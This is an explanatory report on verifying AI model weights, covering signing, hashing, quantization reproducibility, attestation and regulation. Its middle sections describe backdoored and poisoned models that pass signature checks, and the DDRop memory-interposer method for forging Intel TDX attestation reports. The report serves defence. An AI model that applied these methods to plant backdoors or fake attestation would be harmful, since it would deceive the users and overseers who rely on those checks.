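NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signed models include a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify it with NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature proves that NVIDIA released this copy but not that it matches Meta's original.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's model hub, that automatically signs models during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity, which requires no effort from the developer. However, an intruder with enough control over the hub might be able to sign altered models too. Developers can guard against this by signing their models before uploading them.

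Google, Meta and Microsoft all contributed to OMS, but neither OpenSSF nor CoSAI names an AI laboratory that signs all its open-weight releases. Checking signatures is also uncommon. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that operators still have to set up their own signature checks for the models their servers download. Red Hat, a software company, distributes a tool for this. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for running models, but the proposal was still under review in mid-2026.

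### How long verification takes

Kliukovkin measured how long it takes to hash files of different sizes. The larger size in the table is typical of a model with 70 billion weights stored at 16 bits each.

| Size | Download only | Hash during download | Hash after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190 seconds | 190 seconds | 204 seconds |
| 140 GB | 37 minutes | 37 minutes | 57 minutes |

Hashing during the download took almost no extra time because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Hashing the larger file afterward added 20 minutes because the server had to read it all from disk again. The test disk handled only about 130 megabytes a second, so this would be faster on many servers. Checking the signature takes additional time that does not depend on the model's size.

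Operators may want to check a model every time they load it, because an insider could alter the stored file at any time. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights. Their system hashes the weights on the GPU as they arrive in its memory, and was up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor. One of its methods splits the weights into blocks, hashes many blocks at once, and then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left.

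### What a signature check can miss

| What happened | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| An intruder at the model hub edited the weights | Fails |
| An impostor signed an altered copy | Fails if the user specified the developer's identity |
| An intruder substituted an older model from the same developer | Passes unless the user also checks the name and version |
| An insider edited the weights before the developer signed them | Passes |
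| The developer planted a backdoor or trained on poisoned data | Passes |
| A bit flipped in memory after the model loaded | Passes |

An intruder who controls the storage can also delete the signature. Kliukovkin therefore recommends that software refuse to load a model whenever verification fails or cannot run, including when the signature is missing. A setting that only warns the operator gives no protection.

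CoSAI advises developers to sign model weights as soon as they produce them, which leaves insiders less time to alter the weights before signing. Gan and Ghodsi cite one insider attack, in which an intern sabotaged models at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. CoSAI also advises users to verify a model immediately before loading it. If the files sit in a shared folder after the check, another program could still change them.

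### Why quantized and merged copies break the chain

Anyone who fine-tunes, quantizes or merges a model creates new files that the original signature does not cover. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. If a weight is 0.4 in one model and 0.6 in another, averaging makes it 0.5, and neither developer's signature matches the merged file.

The person who quantizes a model can sign the new file, but the signature shows only who made it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes that a dishonest person could sign a backdoored copy just as easily. To confirm that a copy is faithful, someone else must quantize the original again and get the same file, bit for bit.

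Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026 and examined the 198 that contained model weights. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization with certainty, because none fully recorded how its owner had built the quantization program, including the compiler settings. The original weights and any calibration data (statistics on which weights matter most) were available for up to 148 of them.

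Those settings affect rounding. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. It gets 0.01 if it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, but 0.0088 if it rounds only at the end. A quantization program makes similar calculations to choose a scale for each block of weights, so a small rounding difference can change the stored numbers.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four of the repositories. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one. After supplying the rounding setting and the number format for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on x86 processors, the type in most servers. For one model, they also recomputed the calibration data from the same text the publisher had used. None of the 186 recomputed entries exactly matched the published values, and using the new data changed 141 of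 the model's 335 weight arrays.

Without an exact match, an inspector must decide whether the differences are innocent. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding differences, and a targeted edit escaped their statistical test. Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2 changed about 0.0002% of the weights. An exact match is therefore much better evidence than a close one, but it would not reveal a backdoor that someone had planted in the original weights for honest quantization to activate.

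### Records of origin

A provenance record is a signed statement of how a file was made. In SLSA, a software security framework, this record lists who built the file, the instructions and settings they used, and the hashes of all its inputs, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). A quantized model's record could include the hash of the original weights. A user could compare this hash with the one in the developer's signed manifest to link the quantized copy to the original.

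CoSAI treats a single signature as the lowest of three levels of protection. The second level links each model to the models it came from, and the third adds detailed records that software can check automatically. A hospital could then reject any model without a documented source. OMS does not yet support such records, but its developers plan to add them.

A record may be false, and CoSAI's approach relies on users to stop trusting anyone who signs a false one. Liu and Tsai want records complete enough for others to test. These would include the program's build settings and the exact calibration data, which none of the existing specifications they examined requires. They also recommend a compiler setting that made the program produce identical files on the two types of computer they tested. The setting barely affected quality, with a perplexity of 10.750 compared with 10.744.

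Recomputing only part of a model saves work but can easily miss a small edit. If someone altered 10 of 10,000 blocks, an inspector would have to recompute about 2,600 randomly chosen blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat than quantization because outsiders rarely have the private training data, so users usually have to trust the record without checking it.

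### Proving which weights a server is running

A cloud customer cannot read the server's memory to hash the weights. Confidential computing partly solves this problem. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine, a software-based computer that shares the server with others, and shields it from the cloud provider. It also hashes the software that the virtual machine starts with, producing a launch measurement. In remote attestation, the customer requests a hardware-signed report containing this hash and compares the measurement with the expected value.

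The weights usually load after the virtual machine starts, so the launch measurement may not include them. In that case, the measured software must hash the weights itself and run them only if the hash matches the expected value. A customer who trusts the software can then infer which weights the server loaded.

Researchers have repeatedly defeated these protections with hardware attached to the server's memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, which worked against the latest systems from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because its product was not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) also considered such attacks out of scope.

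De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* (September 2026) that a device made from $159 worth of parts could help forge an attestation report. The device sits between a memory module and the server. It makes selected write commands look faulty so that the module discards them, and it blocks the resulting error signal. The old encrypted data stays in place, and the processor decrypts it without detecting that it is out of date.

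To forge a report on Intel's TDX system, the attacker starts their own virtual machine. Intel's firmware tries to clear a new page table for it, but the device drops those writes and leaves entries that the attacker prepared. These entries let the virtual machine access all of the server's memory, including its own launch measurement. The attacker replaces that measurement with one from a trusted virtual machine, and the firmware signs the false report. A dishonest provider could therefore run an altered model and still pass the customer's check.

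The attack also threatens private data. In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could switch a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode and then read its memory unencrypted. Each attempt at the switch had a 50% chance of success. A stronger mode prevents the switch, but an attacker can still forge the report.

The attacker needs control of the server's main system software and brief physical access to install the device. A remote intruder would rarely have both, but a data center technician might. DDRop also affects AMD's SEV-SNP, though the researchers forged reports only on Intel's system. *Mior* (2026) describes a separate attack on SEV-SNP that forges reports using software alone. Remote attestation still makes tampering harder, but a customer should not rely on it alone for protection against a dishonest cloud provider.

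### What laws and official guidance require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorized people to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to model poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulation of pretrained components used in training. Feng and Tramèr's altered base models would be an example. The article does not specifically require hashes or signatures.

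These rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the deadline from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness or screening job applicants (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The deadline for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices, is August 2028. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the reform mainly bought time for the EU itself.

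Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its explanatory text mentions leaks, theft and unauthorized access, and suggests securing the weights.

US and UK guidance is more specific about integrity but not binding. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners, advises developers to share hashes or signatures of model files as soon as training ends. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and its partners, advises organizations that run models to use digital signatures and checksums to confirm each component's origin and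 integrity. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers to publish hashes for any model components they share.

In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, Sherman (2025) warns that established security standards do not adequately address poisoned training data or backdoors. He recommends that organizations also test how their models behave and investigate their suppliers' security practices.
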